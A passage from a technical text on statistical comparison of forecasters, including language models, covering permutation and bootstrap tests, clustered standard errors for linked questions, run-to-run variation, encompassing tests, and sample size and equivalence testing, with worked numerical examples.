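|---|---|---|
| Sign-flip permutation test | Reverse the sign of each score difference at random, thousands of times, and count how often the mean ends up at least as far from zero as the real one | Questions are independent, and if the forecasters are equally good, a difference of +*x* is as likely as −*x* |
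| Bootstrap | Draw 400 questions at random from the 400, allowing repeats, thousands of times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the means | Questions are independent, and the sample contains rare outcomes in roughly the right proportion |
| Sign test | Count the questions on which the model did better | Questions are independent, and the median difference is what matters |

Reversing the sign of a difference amounts to swapping the labels "model" and "baseline" on that question. *Forecast evaluation II* (Thorarinsdottir, 2021) presents this permutation test as an alternative to the Diebold-Mariano test. It is especially convenient for tests with few questions. If the model won by the same amount on all ten questions, only two of the 1,024 combinations of signs would give a mean as far from zero, so the p-value would be about 0.002. On the invented test, the method would give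 a p-value of about 0.013, almost the same as the 0.012 from the paired *z*.

The assumption of symmetry is usually false for differences in Brier scores. Suppose the baseline gives every event a probability of 0.30, the model gives 0.02, and the true probability is 0.16. The two have the same expected Brier score because 0.16 is halfway between their forecasts. But the model's score is better by 0.09 on the 84% of questions that turn out no and worse by 0.47 on the 16% that turn out yes.

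A sign test would wrongly favor the model here. Over 400 questions, the model would win about 336, nearly 14 standard deviations above the 200 expected by chance, despite having no advantage in average score. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, explain that the sign test concerns the median, which equals the mean only when the distribution of score differences is symmetric. Reporting how many questions the model won is close to reporting a sign test. The related Wilcoxon signed-rank test accounts for the size of each difference but also requires symmetry.

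The permutation test is much less sensitive to asymmetry in the score differences when there are many questions, because it uses the sizes of the differences and not just their signs. The bootstrap doesn't need symmetry, but the analyst has to draw each question with both of its scores to keep the benefit of pairing. When differences are correlated over time, the analyst can draw blocks of consecutive forecasts instead of single ones.

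None of these methods can make up for outcomes that are missing from the data. If a model gives a probability of 0.1% to events that have a real chance of 1%, probably none of them will happen in a sample of 50 such questions. Every bootstrap sample drawn from those 50 will then make the model look good.

### Forecasts, models and methods

A significant result shows that one set of forecasts was better than another by more than luck would explain. Diebold insists that he and Mariano designed the test only to compare forecasts, but economists began using it to compare models, for example to decide whether unemployment belongs in an equation for inflation. They fitted two equations to the first part of the data, forecast the rest, and applied the test to the errors. Diebold objects that this wastes data, because an economist who has the equations can compare them using all of it, with a penalty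 for the number of variables.

Hansen and Timmermann reply in *Comment* (2015) that forecasting held-back data gives some protection against picking a model that did well by luck. They simulated a search among useless equations, each with four explanatory variables. A single equation had a 5% chance of appearing to beat the true model by a significant margin on the data used for fitting, but a researcher had to try 4,845 equations to reach the same chance on new data. The protection is limited because choosing a convenient date to split the data can more than quadruple the false positive rate.

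Outsiders usually have to judge a commercial language model by its forecasts alone. The full-record comparisons that Diebold prefers require the model's fit to its training data and the number of parameters its developer estimated, and outsiders usually have neither.

In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2003, published in final form in 2006), Giacomini and White instead compared whole forecasting methods. A method includes the equation, the way the forecaster estimates it and how much past data goes into it. A correct equation with many poorly estimated parameters can forecast worse than a crude one with few parameters. For a language model, the method would include the prompt, the search tool and any recalibration.

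They also proposed testing whether anything known on the forecast date helps predict which forecaster will do better. Suppose a model leads its baseline by 0.03 on 200 political questions and trails by 0.03 on 200 economic ones. The mean difference is zero, so a Diebold-Mariano test would find no difference. A conditional test that included the topic could detect the pattern, and using the model for politics and the baseline for economics would improve the average score by 0.015 per question over using either alone. If the only variable is a constant, the conditional test reduces to the Diebold-Mariano test. Irrelevant variables make real patterns harder to detect, and leaving out a relevant one can hide them completely.

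This test's null hypothesis is that the two forecasters have equal expected accuracy on every occasion, given everything known at the time. With squared errors and two different forecasts, this is true only if the expected outcome is exactly halfway between the forecasts every time. Giacomini and White used this fact to build their simulations, but Zhu and Timmermann argue that it makes the hypothesis untenable. When forecasters estimate their equations from recent data, the halfway point depends on their estimation errors, and there is no reason why inflation or an election result should depend on those errors.

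Giacomini and White's basic test for forecasts one step ahead relies on that hypothesis to rule out correlation over time in the differences. When the forecasters are equal only on average, the differences can be correlated and the standard error can be wrong. In the simulation with 100 skewed observations, their test found a false difference 26% of the time, compared with 20% for the Diebold-Mariano test. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) gives a counterexample in which the null hypothesis is true but the test statistic grows without limit as data accumulate. The counterexample also contradicts a claim that Diebold made about his own test.

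Conditional comparisons can still be useful despite the objection. A developer can regress the score difference on the topic, with robust standard errors, to find out whether the lead differs between politics and economics. This only requires a hypothesis about averages, which could easily be true.

*A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) addresses the case where an analyst wants to compare the underlying models but sees only their forecasts. A forecaster who estimates a model from limited data gets slightly wrong parameters, and this error affects many forecasts at once. Earlier methods could correct for it only if the analyst knew the model, the estimation method and the amount of data used, details that commercial forecasters rarely disclose.

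They solve this by sliding a short window along the record, calculating the mean score difference inside it at each position, and taking the largest difference in either direction. The significance threshold has to be higher than usual because the largest of many values will often be large by chance. They prove that the estimation error within each window becomes negligible if the window grows more slowly than the whole record.

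The method can also find brief periods when one forecaster was better, which an average over the whole record might hide. An application to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters found that the professionals beat simple statistical methods mainly during recessions and did about equally well at other times. A significant result therefore doesn't show that a forecaster is better on average. The method also needs a long, ordered record, so it suits a model's monthly inflation forecasts better than its forecasts on 400 questions that opened in the same few weeks.

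### Models that give a different answer each time

A language model can give 0.55 on one run and 0.70 on the next, with the same question and the same prompt. Suppose that its forecasts for a question average *m* over many runs and vary around that average with variance *v*. The expected Brier score of a single run is

(*m* − *y*)² + *v*,

so the variation makes the score worse by exactly *v*. If the runs have a standard deviation of 0.10, *v* is 0.01, which is half the invented model's lead. Averaging the forecasts from five independent runs cuts the penalty to 0.002. An invented model with this much variation would improve from 0.190 to 0.182, and its lead over the baseline would grow from 0.020 to 0.028.

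A single run and the average of five runs are different forecasters, so the developer should state which one the claim is about. If buyers will run the model once, the developer should test single runs. The ordinary standard error already accounts for variation between runs if that variation is independent across questions.

Extra runs do not count as extra questions. If a developer ran the model five times on each of the 400 questions and treated the results as 2,000 independent forecasts, the standard error would fall from 0.0080 to about 0.0036 and *z* would rise from 2.5 to 5.6, even though the test included no new outcomes. To measure single-run performance more precisely, the developer can average the five scores on each question and analyse the 400 averages, which reduces the noise from the runs but not the random variation in the outcomes.

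Training adds another source of variation, as the repeated runs by Turtel and colleagues showed. A test of one trained model applies only to that model, however many questions it includes. Suppose a training method is equally likely to produce a model slightly better than the baseline and one slightly worse. On average the method has no advantage, but a large enough test of one trained model will nearly always find a significant difference. A developer who claims a training method gives better forecasts needs to train several models and compare their results.

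### When the model nearly copies the baseline

When a model repeats the market price on most questions, those questions increase the sample size without adding evidence. If the model departs from the price on only 20 of 400 questions, only those 20 are informative, and the normal approximation may be very poor.

For example, suppose the price on those 20 questions is 0.05 and the model lowers it to 0.02. The model gains 0.0021 on each question that turns out no and loses 0.0579 on each that turns out yes. If all 20 turn out no, the mean difference over the 400 questions is only about 0.0001, but its estimated standard error is even smaller, so *z* is 4.6. The permutation test and the bootstrap would also find a clear advantage, because the data contain no losses.

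Yet this result is weak evidence. A single yes among the 20 events would have put the model behind. If the true probability of each event is 0.035, halfway between the two forecasts, the model and the market are equally accurate. If the events are also independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.965²⁰, or 49%, so a test that should give false positives 5% of the time would give one about half the time.

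The developer can check for this by simulation. For each question on which the forecasts differ, the simulation sets the event's probability halfway between them and draws random outcomes. The developer then counts how often the model's simulated lead is at least as large as its real one. In this example that happens 49% of the time, so the lead is very weak evidence that the model is better. The simulation assumes that the forecasters are equally accurate on every question, not just on average, but the developer can still use it to detect when a small p-value depends on the absence of rare events. Reporting how many questions had forecasts more than, say, 0.05 apart would also warn readers of this problem.

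Economists face a related problem when two forecasting equations differ only in variables that don't help prediction. As the data accumulate, the forecasts become nearly identical and the variance of their score differences shrinks towards zero. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) shows that the Diebold-Mariano statistic may then no longer follow a normal distribution.

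To fix this, they add a small amount of random noise to the statistic and adjust the standard error to match. The noise dominates when the forecasts are almost identical, which restores the normal distribution, and becomes negligible when they clearly differ. In their simulations, this kept the false positive rate close to its intended level. But two analysts with the same data can get different p-values, so they should publish the random numbers they used. Corradi and colleagues also choose the amount of noise using details of how the forecaster fitted the equations, which outsiders would not have for a language model.

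### Whether the model adds information

An encompassing test is often more useful than a comparison of scores when a model stays close to a strong baseline. One forecast encompasses another if mixing in the second cannot make the first more accurate. Harvey and colleagues give the first forecast weight 1 − *δ* and the second weight *δ*, then test the null hypothesis that the best *δ* is zero. They present the test for forecasts of quantities such as inflation, but the same algebra works for probabilities under the Brier score, which is also a squared error.

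To test whether a model adds anything to the market price, the analyst calculates

*c* = (*p* − *b*)(*y* − *b*)

for each question, where *b* is now the price. This is positive when the outcome falls on the side of the price towards which the model had moved. The analyst then applies the Diebold-Mariano method to *c* instead of *d*. The test is one-sided, because only a positive average means that the model deserves some weight. The best weight is the average of *c* divided by the average of (*p* − *b*)².

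The two quantities are closely related:

*d* = 2*c* − (*p* − *b*)².

A model that beats the price on average must therefore have a positive average *c*, so the encompassing test is mainly useful when the model loses or ties. Suppose that a market prices a group of events at 0.50, the model gives them 0.80, and 60% of them happen. The model is right that the price is too low, but its own estimate is much too high. Its average score difference is −0.03, so it loses to the market. But the average of *c* is +0.03, and the best weight for the model is 0.03/0.09, or one third, which gives a blended forecast of 0.60.

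A positive result can also come from a bias in the price. In the same example, a program that assigned 0.60 to every event would pass the test without using any information about individual events, because the market had priced them all too low. The developer can guard against this by recalibrating the price on earlier questions, as Tiwari and colleagues did, or by using a version of the test that allows for bias.

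The encompassing test has the same problem when the model disagrees with the price in too few cases. When the model repeats the price, *c* and *d* are both zero. In the example with 20 altered prices, all 20 values of *c* would be positive if none of the events happened, and the test would again exaggerate the evidence.

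## Correcting for questions whose outcomes are linked

The p-value of 0.012 for the hypothetical test was calculated as if its 400 questions were independent. Suppose they come in 50 groups of eight, each about one election, one budget or one central bank meeting. A single surprise can then decide most of the questions in a group, and a model that guessed it correctly beats the baseline on all of those questions at once. If the questions within each group are moderately correlated, the p-value rises to about 0.14, even though the forecasts and outcomes are unchanged.

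### Where the links come from

A cluster is a group of questions whose outcomes share a cause. The cause is often one event, such as an election that settles who becomes president, which party controls the legislature and which laws pass the following year, but it can also be one day in the markets. Paleka and colleagues list 509 questions in ForecastBench's question bank that ask whether a particular share would close higher on one date than on another. If a model gives each share a 55% chance of rising and the baseline gives 50%, which of them scores better on all 509 questions depends largely on whether the stock market as a whole rises.

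The way questions are written and collected can also link their outcomes. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes that economic questions are often split into ranges, such as inflation below 2%, between 2% and 3%, and above 3%, so one published figure settles all three. Two forecasting sites may carry the same question in different words. Researchers may also ask one question on several dates. *AIA Forecaster* turned 322 questions into 1,610 by asking each at five points before it resolved. The five forecasts for a question can differ, but all are scored against the same outcome.

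The same problem affects tests of a model's confidence in its own answers. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) uses 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, drawn from only 34 documents. One document supplied 63 questions, while the median document supplied six. A model that misreads a document may get several questions about it wrong.

### When a link matters

Linked outcomes do not always make a comparison less certain. The effect depends on how the model's forecasts differ from the baseline's. The score difference on question *i* can be written as

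*d*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ² − *p*ᵢ² + 2(*p*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)*y*ᵢ,

where *p* is the model's forecast, *b* the baseline's and *y* the outcome. Once both forecasts are fixed, only the last term can vary, so the covariance between two score differences is

4(*p*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)(*p*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ) × Cov(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ).

When *i* and *j* are the same question, this reduces to the single-question variance from the paired test. *Foresight Arena* assumes that markets on different topics are independent, so all the other terms are zero.

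Suppose two questions ask whether a party will win the presidency and whether it will win the senate. Each has a true probability of 0.50, and the correlation between the outcomes is 0.6. The baseline gives 0.40 to both and the model gives 0.60 to both. The model's total lead over the two questions then has a standard deviation of 0.36, compared with 0.28 if the outcomes were independent. Now suppose the model gives 0.60 for the presidency but 0.20 for the senate. If the party wins both, the model gains on the first question and loses on the second. The standard deviation falls to 0.18 because the correlation makes such offsetting results more likely.

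Rewording the questions doesn't change this. If the second question asked whether the party would *lose* the senate, the covariance of the outcomes and the gap between the model's forecast and the baseline's would both change sign, and the two changes would cancel. The result depends on whether the model, compared with the baseline, favors the same side of the underlying event in both questions.

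When questions ask which range a value will fall in, their outcomes have a negative covariance because only one range can be correct. Suppose that three inflation ranges have true probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the baseline gives these probabilities. If a model moves 0.2 from the lowest range to the highest, both changes help it when inflation falls in the highest range, and the variance of its total lead over the baseline is 43% larger than it would be for independent questions. If a model instead adds 0.1 to all three probabilities, it loses to the baseline by the same total whichever range occurs, so the variance of its total lead is zero.

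The formula covers only luck in the outcomes. Questions on the same topic are also linked by the model's skill at that topic, which matters if the developer wants to make a claim about future questions on other topics. If the model is good at elections and poor at budgets, for example, its average lead depends on how many elections happened to be in the test. The clustered standard error reflects both luck in the outcomes and differences in skill between topics.

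### The clustered standard error

The calculation starts from the 400 score differences and the mean lead of 0.020. The analyst subtracts the mean from each difference and adds up what is left within each cluster, which gives one total *T* per cluster. Then

standard error = √(*T*₁² + *T*₂² + … + *T*_G²)/*n*,

where *G* is the number of clusters and *n* the number of questions. If the questions in a cluster are unrelated, their deviations partly cancel before the squaring. If the model tends to win or lose them together, the totals are large. The analyst doesn't need to know how strong the link is, because the totals already reflect it. With one question per cluster, the formula gives the ordinary standard error.

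A simpler formula shows how much a link costs. If every cluster has *m* questions and any two score differences in the same cluster have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the mean is larger than for independent questions by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of questions by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would carry as much information. With eight questions per cluster and a correlation of 0.25, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.25, or 2.75:

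| | 400 independent questions | 50 clusters of 8, correlation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 400 | 145 |
| Standard error | 0.0080 | 0.0133 |
| Mean lead divided by standard error | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.012 | 0.14 |
| 95% interval for the lead | 0.004 to 0.036 | −0.007 to 0.047 |

The right-hand column uses a *t*-distribution with 49 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of clusters. The best single estimate of the model's lead is still 0.020, but the data are now consistent with the model being anywhere from slightly worse than the baseline to much better, so the developer can no longer claim to have shown an advantage.

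Adding questions to the same clusters helps very little. If the developer wrote another eight questions about each of the 50 events, the effective sample size would rise from 145 to only 168. Another 50 events with eight questions each would raise it to 291. However many questions the developer writes about the original 50 events, the effective sample size can't exceed 50/0.25, or 200.

Weak correlations can also greatly reduce the effective sample size when a cluster is large. If every pair of the 509 share-price questions had a correlation of 0.2 and all the questions resolved on the same day, the whole set would provide about as much information as five independent questions.

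### Clustering in tests of language models

Social scientists used clustered standard errors long before anyone tested a language model. Miller brought them into language model evaluation in 2024, mainly for reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. On real results from Anthropic's models, clustering made a large difference to two of three tests:

| Test | What the questions in a cluster share | Clustered standard error divided by ordinary one |
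|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One mathematics problem in several languages | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | 1.10 |

A ratio of 3.05 means a design effect of about 9, so DROP's 9,622 questions carried roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. These ratios are for a single model's score. They may be smaller in a paired comparison, because some of the shared difficulty cancels out. The formula above is Miller's version for paired differences. Miller also recommends publishing the number of clusters next to the number of questions, for example "400 questions, 50 clusters", which alerts readers that some questions may be linked.

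Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this advice on small samples. They simulated thousands of tests with 3 to 100 questions in clusters of varying difficulty, then counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. The ordinary, clustered and bootstrap intervals all did so less often than they should have. Only a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own accuracy, drawn from a shared distribution, worked at every size. That model is for answers that are right or wrong, so a developer would have to adapt it before using it on differences in Brier scores. The result is a good reason to distrust clustered standard errors in a small test, but not a reason to use ordinary ones instead.

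*evalci* (2026), a software library, makes the calculation easier. It computes paired and clustered comparisons from a table with one row per question, but the analyst still has to specify which questions have linked outcomes.

### Choosing the clusters

Two questions belong in the same cluster if one piece of news could affect both outcomes. In the invented test, the developer might group questions by election, by bill and by economic release. The test plan should include the grouping along with the other choices.

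Clusters that are too small leave out some links and make the standard error too small. If elections in neighbouring countries tend to swing the same way, giving each election its own cluster misses that link. Larger clusters capture more of these links, but there are fewer of them, so the standard error is estimated less precisely. *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (2023) covers economists' formal tests for choosing between narrower and broader clusters. But when a forecasting test has only a few dozen clusters, the analyst's knowledge of what links the events is probably a better guide than these tests.

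**Overlapping clusters.** A question about the German budget that resolves in June shares a topic with other German questions and a date with other June questions. Neither grouping contains the other. Two-way clustering handles this by calculating three variances, then adding the one for topics to the one for dates and subtracting the one for groups that share both, which would otherwise count twice. Suppose that the standard error is 0.0133 with clusters by topic, 0.0110 by week and 0.0090 by topic and week together. The two-way standard error is

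√(0.0133² + 0.0110² − 0.0090²) ≈ 0.0147.

The critical value should be based on the grouping with fewer clusters. If the invented questions covered many topics but resolved in only 12 different weeks, the test would have 11 degrees of freedom. In small samples, the subtraction in the variance formula can produce a negative variance. The analyst can then merge all overlapping groups, although this may put most of the questions into one cluster.

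**Few clusters.** The fewer the clusters, the larger the lead has to be, in standard errors, to count as significant:

| Number of clusters | Critical value at the 0.05 level | Smallest p-value a sign-flip test can give |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.01 | Practically zero |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 0.25 |

The last column is for a version of the permutation test that reverses the signs of all the score differences in a cluster together. Five clusters allow only 32 combinations of signs, and at least two of them always give a mean as far from zero as the real one, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/32, or 0.0625, even if the model wins every question. The test needs at least six clusters to reach the 0.05 level. It also requires the cluster totals to be symmetric around zero when the forecasters are equally good.

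The bootstrap can likewise resample whole clusters instead of single questions. For daily forecasts, it can resample blocks of days long enough to contain most of the links between outcomes. Published comparisons of AI forecasters use several kinds of resampling, and the choice of unit matters more than how many thousand resamples they take.

**Unequal clusters.** When clusters differ in size, the design effect depends on the size of the cluster that a typical question belongs to. To calculate this size, the analyst squares the cluster sizes, adds them up and divides by the number of questions. Suppose that 120 of the 400 questions are about one presidential election and the rest form 40 clusters of seven. The result is 41, so the effective sample size is 36 if the correlation is 0.25. Using the average cluster size of about ten would give 125 instead.

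The usual formula also becomes unreliable, because it has to estimate the variation of the largest cluster from a single total. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) reports simulations with 50 clusters whose sizes matched the number of companies incorporated in each US state, which made Delaware far larger than the rest. Methods based on the jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the estimate changes, performed well. Research in this area is still active, and *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) added further corrections in November.

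Reporting the model's lead without the largest cluster of linked questions is the most informative part of this correction, and a developer can do it by hand. If a lead of 0.020 falls to 0.002 without the questions about the presidential election, the test mostly measured whether the model got that one election right.

### Many forecasts at each date

Forecasts made at the same time have no natural order, so the lags in an ordinary Diebold-Mariano test can't reliably detect links between them. If the 400 invented questions were sorted by cluster and the test used two lags at full weight, it would capture less than half of the extra variance, and the lead would be 1.9 standard errors from zero instead of 1.5. If the questions were in random order, the test would capture almost none of it, and the lead would look as strong as in the uncorrected test.

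Economists face this problem when they compare forecasts using panel data, such as data on many countries over many years. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data* (Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues, 2020) develops versions of the Diebold-Mariano test for such data. These versions assume that each score difference has three parts: the country's average; the effect of shocks that hit many countries at once, such as a financial crisis; and a remainder that may be linked between neighbouring countries.

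Their most broadly useful test gives full weight to every covariance between countries in the same year and uses lags only between years. When every year has the same countries, this is the same as averaging the score differences within each year and running a Diebold-Mariano test on the yearly averages. The drawback is that precision depends on the number of years. Adding more countries doesn't average out a shock that affects all of them.

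In simulations with common shocks, a test that allowed only for links between neighbours found false differences far too often, and more data did not help. The test with full weights had a false positive rate close to the intended 5% unless there were very few periods. Without common shocks, its rate was still reasonably close, at about 7% with 100 countries and 30 periods.

Akgun and colleagues then compared forecasts of economic growth by the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. This gave 551 pairs of forecasts, but from only 19 years. The score differences moved together strongly across countries, most clearly around the 2008 financial crisis. The OECD's squared error was slightly lower on average, but the difference was far from significant, with or without the correction.

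They did find significant differences after an algorithm sorted the countries into two groups, but the algorithm sorted them by the score differences themselves. This is weak evidence, because sorting countries by which forecaster did better will put each forecaster ahead in one group even if all the differences are noise. In a second application, covering 127 countries from 1991 to 2019, they found a significant difference between the IMF's inflation forecasts and a baseline forecast of no change, especially before the crisis.

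Links between outcomes over time can also hide a model's real advantage, especially over a bad baseline. Suppose a baseline always forecasts 2% inflation, and inflation stays at 7% for two years. The baseline is badly wrong for eight quarters in a row, but the model's large lead in those quarters counts as little more than one piece of evidence. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) shows that the Diebold-Mariano test detects differences less reliably as this dependence grows, and that comparisons with naive benchmarks can have this problem. A non-significant result against a crude baseline may therefore come from the baseline's long runs of errors, even when the model is clearly more accurate.

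### Five price spikes in 30,720 forecasts

Many forecasts can provide little evidence when their outcomes are linked, as a study of Australian electricity prices shows. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could improve forecasts by reading the market operator's notices about power shortages, outages and other events. A small Qwen model turned each notice into data. A conventional statistical program then combined this data with prices, demand and other figures to estimate the probability that a price spike would begin in the next 24 hours. The baseline was a version of the same program without the notices.

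The final test ran from 15 August to 17 October 2026. The program made a forecast every 15 minutes in each of five regions, for a total of 30,720 forecasts over 64 days. Only five spikes began in that time, on three days in October. For each spike, the right answer was "yes" for all 96 forecasts made in its region during the preceding 24 hours, so the 480 forecasts with a yes outcome came from only five events. Those events were not independent either, because three of them began within about two hours on the same morning, in different regions of the same connected market.

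Lin and colleagues had planned for this by resampling three-day blocks, keeping all regions together, because 24-hour windows overlap from one day to the next. All the yes outcomes fell in two of the 22 blocks. The version with the language model had a Brier score 0.37% better than the baseline's, with a 95% interval from 9.74% worse to 1.39% better. Resampling single days instead gave an interval from 3.78% worse to 2.27% better, just over half as wide.

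The interval is so lopsided because the language model's version got its whole lead from the two blocks with spikes, which cover six days in October. Its total squared error was 8.60 points lower than the baseline's in those blocks but 6.63 points higher in the other 20. When the bootstrap draws 22 blocks at random, it misses both blocks with spikes about one time in eight, and the language model's version then looks clearly worse.

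Lin and colleagues call the result inconclusive and warn that even this interval is based on too few informative blocks to describe a wider population. They are right, because no resampling method can establish what would have happened in a season with 30 spikes.

The earlier back-test had far more events, with 51,198 yes outcomes among 365,313 forecasts. In that test, the language model's version was 1.65% better than the baseline, with an interval of 0.54% to 2.74%. But fixed rules that searched the same notices for keywords and figures did almost as well, at 1.47%. In the final test, a constant forecast equal to the actual share of yes outcomes, which nobody could have known in advance, had a better Brier score than any of the models.

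### Betting on one side of an election

Linked questions also give forecasters a reason to gamble. Paleka and colleagues describe a model that must forecast, in September 2024, political and economic events for 2025, such as whether the US government will resume collecting student loan payments. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster estimates each probability under both winners and averages the two, while a gambler picks one winner and answers every question as if that result were certain. If the election is a toss-up, the gambler has about a 50% chance of a very good score and a 50% chance of a very bad one.

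They reduce this to an example with coins. A hidden fair toss decides whether a second coin lands heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time, and the forecasters predict a long series of flips of the second coin. Nobody knows the result of the hidden toss, so the honest forecast for each flip is 1/2. Paleka and colleagues use the logarithmic score, but the expected Brier scores have the same pattern:

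| Forecast for every flip | Coin favours heads | Coin favours tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score but comes second whichever way the coin leans. Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts maximise the expected score, but they don't necessarily maximise the chance of finishing first on a leaderboard. One human forecaster, who won a 2022 contest, admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the chance that each answer was right.

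An ordinary paired test can make the gambler look better than the baseline. Suppose the series has 400 flips, the baseline gives 1/2 every time, and the gambler gives 2/3 and has guessed correctly. The gambler's expected lead is 0.028, which is about 3.5 standard errors if the analyst treats the flips as independent. The gambler guesses correctly about half the time, so about half the time the test will give strong evidence that the gambler beats the baseline, even though the gambler's true average score is 0.028 worse.

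This happens even though any two flips have a correlation of only one ninth. Because all 400 share the same hidden toss, they carry about as much information as nine independent flips. Clustering the standard errors doesn't fix the test either, because there is only one cluster. The deviations from the mean within it add up to exactly zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, and software that doesn't check for this could report an infinite test statistic.

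If a benchmark ranks fifty models, and some lean towards one party and some towards the other, the top model is likely to be one whose lean happened to match the election result. Its score will then overstate its skill, even if nobody intended the model to lean. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models lean in this way, partly because their answers to related questions are often inconsistent.

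One remedy is to test forecasters over several separate periods. A gambler who guesses on three independent toss-ups will get all three right only one time in eight. The forecast dates have to change along with the questions. If the model makes all its forecasts in September 2024, then questions about 2025, 2026 and 2027 all depend on the same election, and the three periods amount to one.

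## Sample size, null results and repeated testing

With 50 clusters of eight questions, the invented model's lead of 0.020 has a p-value of 0.14. Either the model has no real advantage or the test was too small to detect one. Before choosing the number of questions, a developer should calculate how likely the test is to miss a real advantage.

### How many questions a test needs

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a true advantage of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, that takes about

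*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × *s*/*e*)²

independent questions, where *e* is the true mean score difference, or edge, and *s* is the standard deviation of the score difference on single questions. The 1.96 is the significance threshold in standard errors. The 0.84 puts the expected result far enough above the threshold that bad luck pulls it below only one time in five.

In the invented test, *s* is 0.16. For an edge of 0.02, the formula gives (2.80 × 8)², or about 502. Clusters of eight with a correlation of 0.25 multiply the requirement by the design effect of 2.75:

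| True edge | Independent questions | Questions in clusters of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 502 | 1,380 |
| 0.01 | 2,010 | 5,530 |
| 0.005 | 8,040 | 22,100 |

Detecting an edge half as large takes four times as many questions. The developer would have had a 71% chance of detecting a true edge of 0.02 with 400 independent questions, but had only about a 31% chance with 50 clusters. A non-significant result was therefore likely even if the model was as good as it looked. The developer can't know *s* before the outcomes arrive, but can estimate it from earlier questions.

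Small tests also exaggerate the edges they detect. Suppose the true edge is 0.005 and the developer uses 400 independent questions. The standard error is 0.008, so an observed lead must be about 0.016 or more to be significant. The test would produce a lead that large about 9% of the time, and it would overstate the true edge at least threefold.

*Foresight Arena*, which describes a benchmark that scores AI agents against Polymarket prices, gives lower sample sizes: about 350 predictions to detect an edge of 0.02, 1,390 for 0.01 and 5,570 for 0.005. It assumes a standard deviation of 0.15 and a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, which lowers the threshold from 1.96 to 1.645. A two-sided test would raise the requirement for an edge of 0.02 from 350 to about 440. The calculation also treats all markets as independent, although the benchmark picks popular and trending ones in rounds of seven.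 If the score differences within each round had a correlation of 0.25, the requirement would rise from 350 to about 870. *Foresight Arena* acknowledges that several markets on one election would require clustered standard errors.

The paper illustrates its formula with simulated agents. After 50 rounds, the three best-informed agents led the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of the leads was significant. The paper recommends at least 140 predictions before ranking agents. By its formula, a test on 140 predictions would reliably detect only an edge of about 0.03 or more, and 0.03 is the top of the paper's expected range against a busy market.

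*Foresight Arena* also suggests that the standard error shrinks when an agent disagrees more strongly with the market. Its formula implies the opposite, because the standard deviation on a question is proportional to the gap between the two forecasts. A larger gap can still make a test more powerful. If the agent's probabilities are exactly right, its edge is the square of the gap, so doubling the gap doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the edge, and the test needs only a quarter as many questions.

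### Why a null result is not a tie

In the clustered test, the 95% interval for the model's lead runs from −0.007 to 0.047, which includes both zero and 0.040, twice the observed lead. A non-significant difference therefore doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good. If it did, a developer could claim to match any rival by testing on only ten questions. For the same reason, a non-significant gap between AI and expert forecasters doesn't establish parity.

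Showing that two forecasters are about equally good requires a different null hypothesis. The developer fixes a margin in advance, the largest difference that users could ignore. An equivalence test takes as its null hypothesis that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, in one direction or the other. A non-inferiority test asks only whether the model is worse by the margin or more. The developer can read both from the same 95% interval. With the registered plan's 0.01 as the margin, the invented results support these claims:

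| Claim about the model | Where the interval must lie | Independent questions (0.004 to 0.036) | 50 clusters (−0.007 to 0.047) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the baseline | Above 0 | Shown | Not shown |
| Better by enough to matter | Above 0.01 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Not materially worse | Above −0.01 | Shown | Shown |
| Equivalent | Between −0.01 and 0.01 | Not shown | Not shown |

After correcting for clusters, the developer can say that the model isn't materially worse than a constant forecast of 0.30. That gives customers little reason to pay for the model, since the constant forecast is free. Non-inferiority is more useful when the alternative is expensive, such as a panel of human experts or a model that costs ten times as much to run.

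Showing equivalence takes a lot of data, because both ends of the confidence interval have to fit inside the margin. If the two forecasters were equal and the margin was 0.01, the developer would need about 2,690 independent questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

A developer who wants to show equivalence can also cheat by adding easy questions. Suppose the developer adds 1,200 questions to the test with 400 independent questions, and the new answers are so obvious that both forecasters score the same on them. The mean lead falls from 0.020 to 0.005, and the interval shrinks to 0.001 to 0.009. The model now counts as equivalent to the baseline, even though it is still significantly better and no forecast has changed. The plan therefore has to fix the questions along with the margin.

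### Detectable edges and useful ones

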